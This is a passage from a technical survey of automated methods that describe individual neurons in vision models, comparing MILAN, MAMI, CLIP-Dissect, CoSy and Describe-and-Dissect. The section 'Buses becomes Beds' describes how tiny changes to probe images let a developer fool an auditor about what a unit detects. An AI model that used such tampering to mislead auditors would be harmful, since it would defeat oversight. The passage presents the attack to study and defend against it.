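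Hernandez and colleagues call these tests mainly a sanity check of the learned models, not direct evidence that MILAN is useful or reliable for interpretability. They put more weight on practical uses. By searching the descriptions for words such as "face" and checking the hits by hand, they found 142 units selective for human faces in classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces and 213 in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. In a classifier whose training images often had the class name printed in a corner, deleting 13 units described as responding to text raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on images with random, usually wrong names.

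### What goes wrong in individual descriptions

MILAN produced "Noodle dishes" for an AlexNet unit that a worker described as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". Hernandez and colleagues point out that MILAN mistook brass instruments for noodles. The error makes sense if the captioner relied on colour and shape, since a trombone is also shiny, yellow and curved. MILAN also mislabels another unit's brass instruments as flutes.

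The PMI term may make such errors more likely because it favors rare descriptions, including wrong ones that the captioner rates too highly. In an invented example, "yellow objects" has log-probabilities of −3 given the exemplar set and −4 in general, while "noodle dishes" has −3.6 and −9. The captioner alone would choose "yellow objects", which is vague but correct. At λ = 0.2, however, "noodle dishes" scores higher, at −1.8 against −2.2. Hernandez and colleagues don't report which candidates were in the beam.

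MILAN labeled the "sea life" unit "similar color patterns", the kind of phrase that the PMI term is supposed to suppress. That label could have won because the captioner gave every sea creature a very low probability, in which case only different training data would have helped, or because none of them was in the beam, in which case a larger beam might have helped. Where MILAN's description is reasonable but incomplete, the mild weighting may be part of the problem. For a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, MILAN missed the cupcakes, and naming a second item always takes extra words.

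Hernandez and colleagues also show 18 randomly chosen descriptions, which reflect typical quality better than the hand-picked examples. Some are close to the human descriptions, such as "Dog noses" for a BigGAN unit that a worker described as "noses". For a unit annotated "heads and balloons", MILAN produced "Faces of things". It described an AlexNet unit as "Diagonal lines" where a worker wrote "horizontal lines". This pair probably gets a high BERTScore, although the two descriptions name different patterns. For one DINO unit MILAN produced "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on a", so some descriptions are disfluent even with λ = 0.2.

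### MAMI's changes to the captioner

In *MAMI*, Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024) tried to improve MILAN's captioner but kept the idea of choosing descriptions by mutual information. They argue that MILAN performs poorly on data with long annotations. Workers' annotations average five words or fewer, but the longest one for the ResNet152 trained on Places365 has 47 words.

MAMI changes the attention in MILAN's decoder. MILAN uses Bahdanau attention, which passes the decoder's state h_t and an image vector h_s through a small network to get a score, vᵀ tanh(W[h_t; h_s]). MAMI adds Luong attention, which multiplies the two directly, as h_tᵀ W h_s, and self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers, which compares the vectors in a sequence with one another. The decoder receives the sum of all three. The published formula adds the raw scores of the first two to the finished output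 of the third, so it is not entirely clear how they are combined.

Fauzulhaq and colleagues used only the three Places365 networks because they could not get the ImageNet part of the data. They also had to make their own training and test split and retrain MILAN's captioner on it. The table gives F1 BERTScores, with BLEU scores on a scale from 0 to 100 in brackets.

| Data | MILAN, retrained | Luong only | Self-attention only | MAMI |
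|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | .403 (12.4) | .437 (12.9) | .410 (11.1) | .415 (12.9) |
| ResNet152 | .311 (3.9) | .352 (5.6) | .361 (6.8) | .350 (8.5) |
| BigGAN | .531 (30.3) | .546 (24.6) | .533 (34.8) | .533 (32.2) |
| All three | .473 (14.6) | .478 (16.0) | .471 (15.8) | .481 (17.7) |

On the combined data, MAMI has the best score on both measures, but it leads MILAN by only .008 in BERTScore. On each network separately, at least one of the simpler mechanisms has a higher BERTScore than MAMI. The retrained MILAN scores .403 on AlexNet, where Hernandez and colleagues had reported .47, so a different data split and different training settings changed the score by several times MAMI's gain on the combined data. MAMI's improvement in BLEU over the retrained MILAN is larger and appears on every row.

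One example shows the improvement. A worker had listed the tops of buildings, windows, the middle of a pizza, chairs, a table, a shirt sleeve and a wall decoration. MILAN produced "Roofs and roofs" and MAMI produced "Pizza and roofs". MAMI's description is closer to the annotation and reads better, but neither BLEU nor BERTScore can test whether the unit responds to pizza.

### Comparisons by other groups

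Other researchers have compared MILAN with their own methods, using tests that don't depend on MILANNOTATIONS. Oikarinen and Weng tested descriptions of the 1,000 output units of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, because the correct description of an output unit is the name of its class. They used two text encoders, CLIP's and a sentence encoder called mpnet, to measure how similar each description was to the class name.

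| Method | Similarity, CLIP | Similarity, mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | .693 | .295 |
| MILAN | .708 | .279 |
| CLIP-Dissect, Broden's concepts | .739 | .420 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 English words | .790 | .526 |

MILAN is about level with Network Dissection here and well behind CLIP-Dissect. The test is somewhat unfair to MILAN, because ImageNet has classes such as "little blue heron", while a worker would more likely write "blue birds". An output unit also has no activation map, so a mask has no region to mark. In the row with Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect stays ahead even when choosing from the same kind of everyday labels as Network Dissection, which suggests that vocabulary explains only part of the gap.

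In a second test, Oikarinen and Weng took the hidden unit that contributed most to each classification and guessed the image's class from the unit's description. They were right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's descriptions, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Low accuracy is expected, because the most important unit often represents something other than the class. From examples, they conclude that MILAN's descriptions are sometimes very accurate but often too generic, such as "vehicles" for a bus unit.

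Oikarinen and Weng's examples from early layers are more favourable to MILAN. CLIP-Dissect labels one early ResNet50 unit "snorkeling", while MILAN describes fluorescent blue and green objects. They acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit is active and sometimes names an object when the unit detects a colour or pattern.

*CoSy* tests whether units respond to what their descriptions name. It uses a diffusion model to generate images from each description, then computes the AUC on those images. The benchmark covers 50 random units from the second-to-last layer of each of six models. Besides MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, it includes INVERT, which searches an annotated dataset for the label that best separates images that activate the unit from other images.

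| Model and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | .61 | .93 | .93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | .44 | .95 | .96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | .53 | .78 | .89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | .59 | .95 | .73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | .56 | .82 | .85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | .65 | .92 | .94 |

MILAN's scores range from .44 to .65, where .5 is chance. In a check on output units, correct class names scored .98 or .99, and randomly chosen ones scored .44 to .49. So MILAN's descriptions did no better than random labels on the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Scores vary a lot between units, but with 50 units per model, the differences between MILAN and the other two methods are far too large to be due to chance.

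There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. Three of the six people behind *CoSy* also worked on INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC, the same measure the benchmark uses. *CoSy* acknowledges that this may favour INVERT. Neither concern applies to CLIP-Dissect, which does about as well. AUC also penalises broad descriptions more than narrow ones. For the pet unit, "dog" would get a high AUC, while "animal" would score lower with each image of a bear or flamingo.

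Abstract descriptions are the main difficulty. *CoSy* gives "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns" as typical MILAN outputs and says that MILAN's low scores are probably due in large part to the image generator's trouble drawing them. "White areas" could be a correct description of a unit and still fail the test. This objection is weaker for the second-to-last layer. CLIP-Dissect's single words average .95 there on the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, so most of these units have a short description that a diffusion model can draw, and MILAN didn't find it. The objection is stronger for early layers, where colours and edges are often the right answer. MILAN scores about .5 there too, but that figure could largely reflect the image generator.

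Human ratings of real photographs would avoid this problem, since a person can recognize a white area in a picture even if a diffusion model can't draw one on request. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a rating procedure that covers inputs at all activation levels instead of only the top images. Bai and colleagues compared MILAN with Describe-and-Dissect in their own user study.

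Papers disagree about whether MILAN's descriptions tend to be too specific or too generic. Zaigrajew and colleagues write that methods like MILAN often miss broad concepts and give overly crisp descriptions. Both errors can happen, as "Noodle dishes" and "Similar color patterns" show. But Zaigrajew and colleagues leave MILAN out of their main comparison, while Oikarinen and Weng tested it and found that its errors were mostly vague descriptions, as did *CoSy*.

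## How the choice of probe images changes the description

MILAN's captioner describes a unit from only fifteen masked images, so a different set of images can produce a different description of the same unit. Most experiments on this dependence used Network Dissection or other methods with fixed labels, and only some of their results also apply to captions.

### "Buses" becomes "Beds"

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested whether someone could change a unit's description without changing the model. They imagine an auditor who searches a vision model for units that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor can't collect suitable photographs for every kind of model, so the developer supplies the probe images and the auditor checks them by eye. A developer who wants to hide a biased model has a reason to tamper with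 the images, and someone who intercepts them before they reach the auditor could do the same.

The attacker needs access to the subject model, but not to the part of the method that scores descriptions. They make tiny changes to selected images so that the unit's activation falls where the old concept is visible and rises where a new one is. MILAN has no pixel labels showing where a concept appears, so Srivastava and colleagues used the masks from an ordinary run of the method. This limits the attacker to concepts that MILAN already assigned to some unit of the model.

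Their main example is unit 191 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, which MILAN described as "Buses". They altered 800 of the 36,500 images in the Places365 validation set, about 2%, changing each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255. MILAN then described the unit as "Beds". When they limited the changes to 2 steps, the active regions on the buses only shrank. Network Dissection's description changed in the same way after they altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images.

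"Beds" correctly describes the altered exemplar set, since the pictures show beds and activate the unit. But the model hasn't changed, so the unit still responds to buses in ordinary photographs. The description can switch because MILAN uses only 15 of 36,500 images, or 0.04%. An attacker only has to get about fifteen bed pictures to rank above the buses, and the unit's responses to all other images don't affect the description.

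Getting a particular description is harder than the example suggests. Srivastava and colleagues reached the intended description for at most 40% of VGG-16's units. They say success depends on how many images they altered, because too many changes also affect unrelated concepts. For unit 191, they report that the match with "beds" drops sharply above 400 altered images. This seems inconsistent with the 800 images in their main example, which may have used different settings.

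It is easier for an attacker to produce any wrong description than a chosen one. Srivastava and colleagues used BERTScore to measure the similarity between a unit's descriptions before and after the attack. With a limit of 4 steps, the average score was .63 in the first block of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and .42 in the last. On VGG-16 it fell from .89 near the image to .46 in the last convolutional layer. In one case, the attack changed the description from "birds" to "human faces".

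Random noise, which needs no attacker, also changed many descriptions. The table shows the share of units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer whose description changed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 0.02 is about 5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Images with noise | MILAN | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | all | 18% | 1% |
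| 0.02 | all | 29% | 6% |
| 0.05 | all | 42% | 18% |
| 0.05 | one in five | 16% | 4% |

Srivastava and colleagues counted a MILAN description as changed if its BERTScore with the original was .642 or lower, a cut-off they chose by judging 500 pairs by hand. Under this cut-off, "blue areas in pictures" and "blue skies" count as different descriptions, as do "trees and flowers" and "green colored objects", although both descriptions in each pair could fit the same unit. The MILAN column therefore overstates how many descriptions became wrong. Noise also alters both the unit's activations and the pictures that the captioner sees. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so some descriptions may have changed even though the unit's exemplar set stayed much the same.

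Network Dissection is steadier under noise, perhaps because it compares masks over the whole dataset and can only assign labels from its list. Srivastava and colleagues still changed its label for more than 80% of units in the higher layers by making designed changes to fewer than 10% of the images, with a limit of 4 steps.

Several obvious defences did poorly:

- **Looking at the images.** The altered pictures look the same as the originals.
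- **Checking the model's accuracy.** MILAN's probe images are the subject model's validation images, so a drop in accuracy might reveal tampering. The attack on unit 191 lowered accuracy by less than 2%.
- **Hiding the scoring.** An auditor could keep the pixel labels and the scoring function secret. The attack on Network Dissection still changed 46% of units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer with a limit of 6 steps, compared with 96% when the attacker had the labels.
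- **Adversarial training.** A model that has seen such altered images in training is harder to manipulate. In the third block of a ResNet50, the success rate against Network Dissection fell from 98.6% to 76.0% with a limit of 4 steps. This defence is also of little use to an auditor, who has to describe the model as it is.

An auditor could instead regenerate the descriptions using photographs the developer never handled. Srivastava and colleagues don't test this, but their attack works only through images the attacker has altered. But using a different dataset can change the descriptions even if nobody has tampered with either one.

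### The same units on two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran Network Dissection twice on a ResNet18 trained on Places365, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) as the probe dataset and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. In the second-to-last layer, 123 units got a label above the usual IoU threshold of 0.04 from both datasets. The two labels named very different things for 69 of these units, according to the supplement, which lists all 123. The main text gives the count as 60.

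| Unit | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (.082) | potted plant (.194) |
| 435 | runway (.072) | airplane (.189) |
| 239 | pool table (.069) | horse (.171) |
| 257 | tent (.042) | bus (.279) |
| 384 | washer (.043) | bicycle (.201) |
| 446 | pool table (.193) | TV (.086) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two rows as agreement and the other four as disagreement. Polysemantic units seem to explain few of the disagreements. A unit that responds to both pool tables and horses would get whichever label suits the dataset, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues computed the IoU of both labels for each of the 69 units, only 7 were above 0.04 on both.

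So most of the 69 units are not simply detectors of two things. Some of the labels may be poor. "Tent" and "washer" barely pass the IoU threshold, while the Pascal labels for the same units have an IoU five or six times as high. Network Dissection can assign a label this weak even if the images that activate the unit most in that dataset have little in common.

Some of the disagreement is specific to fixed label sets, because each dataset has its own list of concepts and a unit can't get a label that is missing from the list. The lists also differ in their names and categories. ADE20k uses "autobus" where Pascal uses "bus", and Pascal's "potted plant" is narrower than ADE20k's "plant". A captioner has its own vocabulary, which stays the same when the probe dataset changes, so it could write "bus" for images from both datasets.

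The other cause is the images themselves, so it also affects captioning. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of ADE20k's (about 100). Images with the same scene label also differ between the datasets. ADE20k's bedroom images show whole rooms, while Pascal's tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed. A captioner might well describe a unit that responds to bedrooms as "bedrooms" when shown ADE20k images and "sleeping animals" when shown Pascal images.

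Frequency can even outweigh the strength of a unit's response. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed for both pool tables and dogs, with a mean of 4 for pool tables, a mean of 3 for dogs, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. Each dataset has 50 images of pool tables, and the exemplar set contains every image whose activation exceeds 5.5.

| Dataset | Pool tables above 5.5 | Dogs above 5.5 |
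|---|---|---|
| 100 dogs, as in ADE20k | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 1,200 dogs, as in Pascal | 3.3 | 7.5 |

With 1,200 dogs in the probe set, most of the exemplars are dogs, even though a typical pool table activates the unit more than a typical dog does. A captioner would probably describe this unit as a dog detector on one dataset and a pool table detector on the other, and each description would be true of its exemplar set.

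Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test a captioner, so the share of descriptions that would change is unknown. It could be smaller than 69 of 123, because differences between the lists would disappear, or larger, because a sentence can change in more ways than a label.

They recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they kept the ResNet18's features, reset its last layer and retrained that layer on the probe images to reproduce the model's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k seems to resemble Places365 more than Pascal does, but is still far from equivalent to it. The recommendation is easier to follow for captioning than for Network Dissection because captioning doesn't need labeled probe images. They can come from the model's own validation set, as they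 usually do for MILAN.

If the probe images match the training data, the descriptions may not apply when the model later processes other kinds of images. For example, a description based on everyday photographs gives little information about how a unit responds to X-rays. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations from a probe dataset hold only for images from the same distribution.

### Below the top fraction of a percent

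Even with a suitable dataset, the top images are a tiny and unusual sample of what activates a unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on a classifier comes from these images. They set one unit at a time to zero in a ResNet50 and recorded what happened on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The impact of a unit on an image x is

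I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

Here ΔAcc(x) is the unit's effect on whether the model classifies x correctly, as a share of all correct classifications. ΔL(x) is the unit's effect on the model's loss on x, as a share of the total loss. A positive impact means the unit helps. Oikarinen and Weng then ranked the images by the unit's mean activation and computed the share of the total impact, in absolute values, that came from the top-ranked images.

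| Images | Earliest layer | Last block | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An exemplar set the size of MILAN's accounts for about 0.25% of a unit's impact because it contains very few images. Each of these images has about nine times the impact of an average image, though in the earliest layer the factor is less than two.

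The measure probably exaggerates how much there is to describe lower down. It adds up absolute values, so many small changes in the loss can amount to a large share. Setting a unit to zero also removes whatever activation it has on an ordinary image, so part of the impact may come from a constant background level that doesn't correspond to any concept.

A description based only on top images can miss other things a unit responds to, as with unit 136 in the last block of the ResNet50. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to the unit's highest activation into eight bands of equal width and plotted which ImageNet classes made up the images in each band. The images in the highest bands are largely of snow and skiing. A captioner given the top fifteen images would probably write something like "winter sports", and the existing methods they tried on this unit explain only these images.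 Lower bands contain many images of dog-like animals. Since these bands hold far more images than the upper ones, the unit may well respond to more dogs than skiers, though less strongly.

About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so roughly 12% of a random sample would be dogs, and only a clearly larger share is evidence that the unit responds to dogs. The two roles may also be related, since ImageNet includes huskies and dog sleds, though Oikarinen and Weng treat them as distinct. Unit 140 is simpler and responds to different kinds of birds in different bands, so "birds" would be a fair description of most of its range.

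To cover a unit's whole range of activations, Oikarinen and Weng describe it as a weighted sum of concepts. Their explanation of unit 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They predict the unit's activation on a new image by multiplying each weight by the probability that the concept is in the image and adding the products. If an image certainly shows skis and has a 50% chance of showing a sled, the ski and sled terms contribute 2.60 + 0.99 = 3.59 to the prediction.

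They used such predictions to compare methods, estimating the probabilities with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A single description, such as MILAN's, counts as a sum with one term. They computed the correlation between predicted and actual activations in the ResNet50's last block on 10,000 images not used to fit the explanations.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MILAN | .09 |
| Network Dissection | .12 |
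| CLIP-Dissect | .19 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from ImageNet's labels | .29 |
| Weighted sum, concepts found with SigLIP | .38 |

MILAN's descriptions barely predict a unit's activation on a random image. The weighted sums predict it better, but the wider range of images may not be the only reason, because they also average more than four concepts per unit. The best version also used a different SigLIP model to find its concepts, which could favour it. When CLIP estimated the probabilities instead, its correlation was still higher than MILAN's, at .30 compared with .08. Even a correlation of .38 explains only about 14% of the variance, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

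La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe each range of a unit's activations separately. They collected the unit's non-zero activations over all positions and images and divided them into five ranges using k-means clustering. For each range, they marked the positions whose activation fell inside it and searched for the logical formula of up to three concepts that overlapped most with those positions. They preferred clustering to fixed percentiles because a fixed boundary can split the activations that belong to one concept. Using more than five ranges mostly produced repeated formulas.

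Two units from the last layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365 show how much images can differ between activation ranges. Unit 455 responds to streets, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises, so a description of its top images would be too narrow but still about streets. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, so a description of one range would not describe the others.

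The lowest activation range usually had no meaningful description. Its formulas were often lists of colours, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". La Rosa and colleagues got the same kinds of formulas from untrained networks, so they treat them as the default output for activations without a pattern. In a sample of 128 units, they found such defaults for 93% of units in the lowest range, 37% in the second, 1% in the third and none in the upper two. A captioner would have the same problem, but it would be harder to notice, because a captioner always produces a description and could give a plausible one for fifteen unrelated images.

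These results suggest that a unit is worth describing only down to a certain activation level. In the ResNet18, that limit was somewhere in the second of five ranges. The limit will differ in other models. La Rosa and colleagues found that in a layer where activations can be negative, the meaningless range was in the middle, around zero.

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected the 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range, a figure they call subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they looked only at the highest activations. It is unclear how La Rosa and colleagues treated the default formulas, which could make almost any unit look as if it responded to unrelated things.

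A further test shows that the top activations still matter. La Rosa and colleagues removed the activations in one range at a time. The network's prediction changed for 9.7% of images when they removed the lowest range, and for 11.6% to 13.8% when they removed any one of the other four. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations, those above Network Dissection's threshold, changed the prediction for 12.9%, about as much as removing a whole range. These activations therefore have an effect out of proportion to their number. The result doesn't contradict Oikarinen and Weng's figures, because the top 0.5% of positions can be spread over far more than fifteen images.

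La Rosa and colleagues used fixed labels throughout. They suggest that captioning methods could start from the same clusters, but leave this to future work.

### Choosing units and grouping images before naming them

A neuron's second meaning can appear among its top images as well as in a lower activation range. When the top images show several things, a single sentence describing them all tends to become a list or a vague phrase. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, therefore sort the images before naming what they show. They use only the top images because they consider descriptions of low activations ambiguous.

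Ji and colleagues first decide whether a unit is worth describing. They divide the 99th percentile of its activations over the probe dataset by the median, and only describe units whose ratio exceeds a threshold. If a unit has a 99th percentile of 6 and a median of 0.5, the ratio is 12, so the unit is far more active on a few images than on a typical one. If the values are 2.4 and 1.2, the ratio is 2, so the unit's activity is fairly steady across images and its top images are just the upper end of that range.

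The ratio suits the second-to-last layer of a classifier, which they focus on. It would not work for most dictionary features, whose median activation is zero. It may also reject a unit that has a real function but responds to many of the probe images, such as a unit that responds to outdoor scenes when half of the images are outdoor scenes.

For each remaining unit, the method takes these steps:

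1. It selects the 20 images with the highest activation and crops each one to the region where the unit is most active.
2. It computes a feature vector for each crop and merges similar crops into groups. The number of groups depends on the silhouette score, which is high when crops are close to their own group and far from the others.
3. CLIP compares the crops in each group with a fixed list of concepts, and the two concepts with the highest average similarity become candidates for that group.
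4. It tests each candidate on generated images. The score is the activation rate, which shows how reliably these images activate the unit.

The method generated the candidate descriptions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" for unit 162 of a ResNet18 from the unit's top-activating images. The activation rate was .26 for the first and .98 for the second, so the method kept only "curly dense coat."

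On the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50, the method's average activation rate was 86.3%, about 1.5 times the 57.9% of CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method. Describe-and-Dissect reached 51.5% and MILAN 46.1%. The gain can't be credited to the selection or the grouping alone, because the last step uses the activation rate to discard bad candidates, which raises the average however the images were chosen. On the output units, the method was about level with CLIP-Dissect. Its descriptions' similarity to the class names was .791 measured with CLIP and .455 with mpnet, compared with .787 and .446 for CLIP-Dissect with the same list of words.

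The first two steps don't depend on the fixed list, so a captioner could also describe each group separately. This would suit the unit for dog faces and cupcakes, because the captioner would no longer have to fit both into one phrase, and the dog images couldn't keep cupcakes out of the description.

Grouping can also separate images that activate a unit for the same reason. If a unit responds to long, thin objects, its crops might be split into groups of chains, poles and snakes. The three descriptions would be accurate but would omit the shape that these objects share. One remedy would be to describe both the individual groups and the whole set, then check whether the group descriptions or the overall description better predicts the unit's activation on new images.

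Grouping doesn't help with unit 136 either, because its dog images are unlikely to be among the top 20. Grouping finds different things that activate a unit at similar levels, so a unit may also need its activation range divided to find things that activate it at different levels.

### What to state about the images

A reader who sees only the description "winter sports" can't tell whether it covers most of what the unit does or only fifteen photographs.

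Researchers who publish neuron descriptions should name the probe dataset and split, give the number of images, and explain how the images relate to the subject model's training data. They should also disclose whether the model's developer supplied the images, and describe any changes to the dataset, such as the crops that Describe-and-Dissect adds to its probe images.

The size of the exemplar set matters relative to the size of the probe dataset. Fifteen images are the top 0.03% of ImageNet's validation set but the top 0.15% of Pascal, so the same number of images covers five times as large a share of the ranking. If the explainer also saw contrastive images, their number and source matter just as much.

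Reporting the highest and lowest activation in the exemplar set, and ideally the unit's median over the whole dataset, can reveal a steep drop in activation that rank alone would hide. In one of Oikarinen and Weng's examples, the top 0.01% of images had activations between 6.37 and 7.84, while those between the top 1% and the top 10% had activations between 1.13 and 2.88. If the dataset contains just four pictures of what the unit responds to, the other eleven images in a set of fifteen may be close to the background level.

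The description depends on whether the method ranks images by mean or maximum activation, and on whether it produces one description for the whole set or a separate one for each group or activation range.

All of this fits in one line, as in this entry for an invented unit: "Winter sports. Top 15 of 50,000 ImageNet validation images by mean activation (range 5.9 to 7.8; median of all images 0.4). One description for the whole set; lower activations not examined."

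## Describe-and-Dissect: captioning each image and summarizing the captions

Describe-and-Dissect chains three existing models, so unlike MILAN it needs no training on annotated units. BLIP, an image captioner, writes a sentence about each exemplar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, condenses the sentences into five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then draws pictures of each candidate, and the subject model's response to these pictures helps decide which candidate becomes the label. Bai and colleagues posted the system in 2024 and published a revised paper in 2025.

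*Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier automated pipeline that uses GPT-3 to list typical features of each class and CLIP to match them to the active image patches, without any captioning.

### Crops compete with whole images

The probe dataset is the ImageNet validation set plus Broden. BLIP captions whole pictures and can't take a mask as input, so Describe-and-Dissect marks the active region by cutting it out:

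1. For each of a unit's highest-activating images, Otsu's method picks a threshold that splits the activation map into foreground and background.
2. A contour-finding routine traces the regions above the threshold and draws a rectangle around each.
3. The largest rectangles become crops, except those that overlap too much with an earlier crop of the same image.

Otsu's method chooses the threshold that maximizes

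σ² = W_b · W_f · (μ_b − μ_f)²

where W_b and W_f are the shares of background and foreground positions, and μ_b and μ_f are their mean activations. In an invented example, the map has the values 0, 1, 0 in the top row, 1, 8, 7 in the middle row and 0, 1, 0 in the bottom row. A threshold between 1 and 7 gives σ² = 8.6, compared with 3.2 for one between 0 and 1 and 4.5 for one between 7 and 8. The crop therefore covers the two cells with 8 and 7. MILAN has one threshold per unit for all images, whereas Otsu's method adapts to each map.

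Bai and colleagues set the overlap limit at an IoU of 4. An IoU can't exceed 1, so as printed the rule would never exclude a crop. They may have meant 0.4.

Describe-and-Dissect adds the crops to the probe dataset, and the subject model processes them like any other image. The exemplar set then consists of the K images with the highest mean activation, whether cropped or whole. Cropping raises the mean by removing inactive surroundings. If the unit in the example responded to the crop exactly as it did to that part of the photograph, the mean would rise from 2 to 7.5.

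Cropping partly corrects the bias of mean activation against small things. However, the method crops only images that already activate the unit strongly. If it also uses the mean to select them, it may never crop a street scene with one small traffic light. A crop can also activate the unit differently from the same region in the full photograph, because the surroundings are gone and the object usually appears larger.

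Describe-and-Dissect keeps whole images in the dataset because crops alone can mislead BLIP. For unit 120 in the third block of a ResNet50, the crops were so small that BLIP tended to write irrelevant captions, while two whole images made the connection to dogs clearer. Bai and colleagues also report that for unit 64 in the first block, crops show only "blue" and whole images add "aquatic", which they count as an improvement. This is doubtful because each activation at the end of the first block depends on a patch of only 35 by 35 pixels, which can show blue or perhaps ripples but hardly an aquatic scene. "Aquatic" may be contextual bias, since large blue areas in photographs are often water.

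### From captions to five candidates

BLIP captions each exemplar separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo then reduces each caption to a short label without unnecessary details. In a second pass, it gets the labels for the whole exemplar set and is told to write one phrase of one to five words that covers most of what they have in common. Describe-and-Dissect collects five such phrases.

The prompt for the second pass contains two worked examples. In one, the captions have only the colour red in common. They mention a girl on a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman, a red dress, a red Chevrolet and a red spool of cable, and the sample answer is "red-themed scenes". In the other, four captions describe coloured or textured backgrounds and the fifth describes a white windmill with a red door. The sample answer, "multicolored textiles", leaves out the windmill.

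These examples seem to influence the wording of the labels. Bai and colleagues show 14 descriptions of units from the first two blocks of the ResNet50, generated with another probe dataset. Seven contain "-themed", as in "blue-themed scenes", "green-themed imagery" and "red-themed produce and backgrounds". A reader could take "blue-themed scenes" to mean that the unit responds to a type of scene, when it may respond to any blue patch.

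### Choosing among the candidates

Stable Diffusion draws ten images for each candidate, and the subject model processes all 50. Describe-and-Dissect ranks them by the unit's mean activation, takes the five best ranks for each candidate, squares them and averages the squares. Squaring penalizes poor ranks more heavily, and using only five of the ten images limits the damage from failed drawings. The candidates themselves then get a rank r, with 1 for the lowest average. The final score is

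score = (5 − r) · s

where s is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's generated images and the exemplar set.

In an invented example, the five best images for "cartons" have ranks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, and those for "cats in boxes" have ranks 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The averages of the squared ranks are 27.6 and 49.4, so "cartons" comes first and "cats in boxes" second. If their similarities to the exemplar set are .60 and .85, their scores are 4 × .60 = 2.40 and 3 × .85 = 2.55, and "cats in boxes" becomes the label. The candidate whose images activate the unit most therefore usually becomes the label, but the second candidate replaces it if its similarity is more than a third higher.

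Bai and colleagues introduced generated images to distinguish what a unit detects from things that accompany it in the probe dataset. The similarity term works against this aim because it gives higher scores to images that resemble the exemplar set, including its accidental contents. They found that the term made no difference to average quality. Volunteers rated descriptions chosen with the full score at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.91 without the similarity term and 3.95 for a plain average of the ranks.

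The score also compares the five candidates only with one another, so if all five are wrong, one of them still becomes the label, even if none of its images activates the unit much.

The selection step is easiest to see in unit 312 in the second block of the ResNet50. GPT-3.5 Turbo first summarized the captions as "Visual Elements". This label fits any picture, so the captions probably described objects with little in common. Another candidate was "colorful festive settings". Images generated from "visual elements" could show almost anything, whereas images of festive settings are reliably bright and varied in colour. The method selected the second candidate, which Bai and colleagues consider more specific and accurate. It is still uncertain whether the unit responds to festive settings or just to many bright colours close together, since either would activate it on the same generated images.

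### What gets lost between the models

Because GPT-3.5 Turbo works from text alone, the final label depends on what BLIP's captions include. A captioner learns to write what people usually say about a picture, mostly which objects it shows and what they are doing, so its captions seldom mention texture, position or contrast. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably can't detect such purely visual properties, which matter most in early layers.

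Summarizing compounds the loss because the summary covers what most captions share. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and 30% of BLIP's captions for striped things mention them. If the captions are independent, the chance that more than half of ten captions mention stripes is only about 5%, compared with 97% if the rate were 80%. The summarizer can therefore treat a property as incidental even when every exemplar has it.

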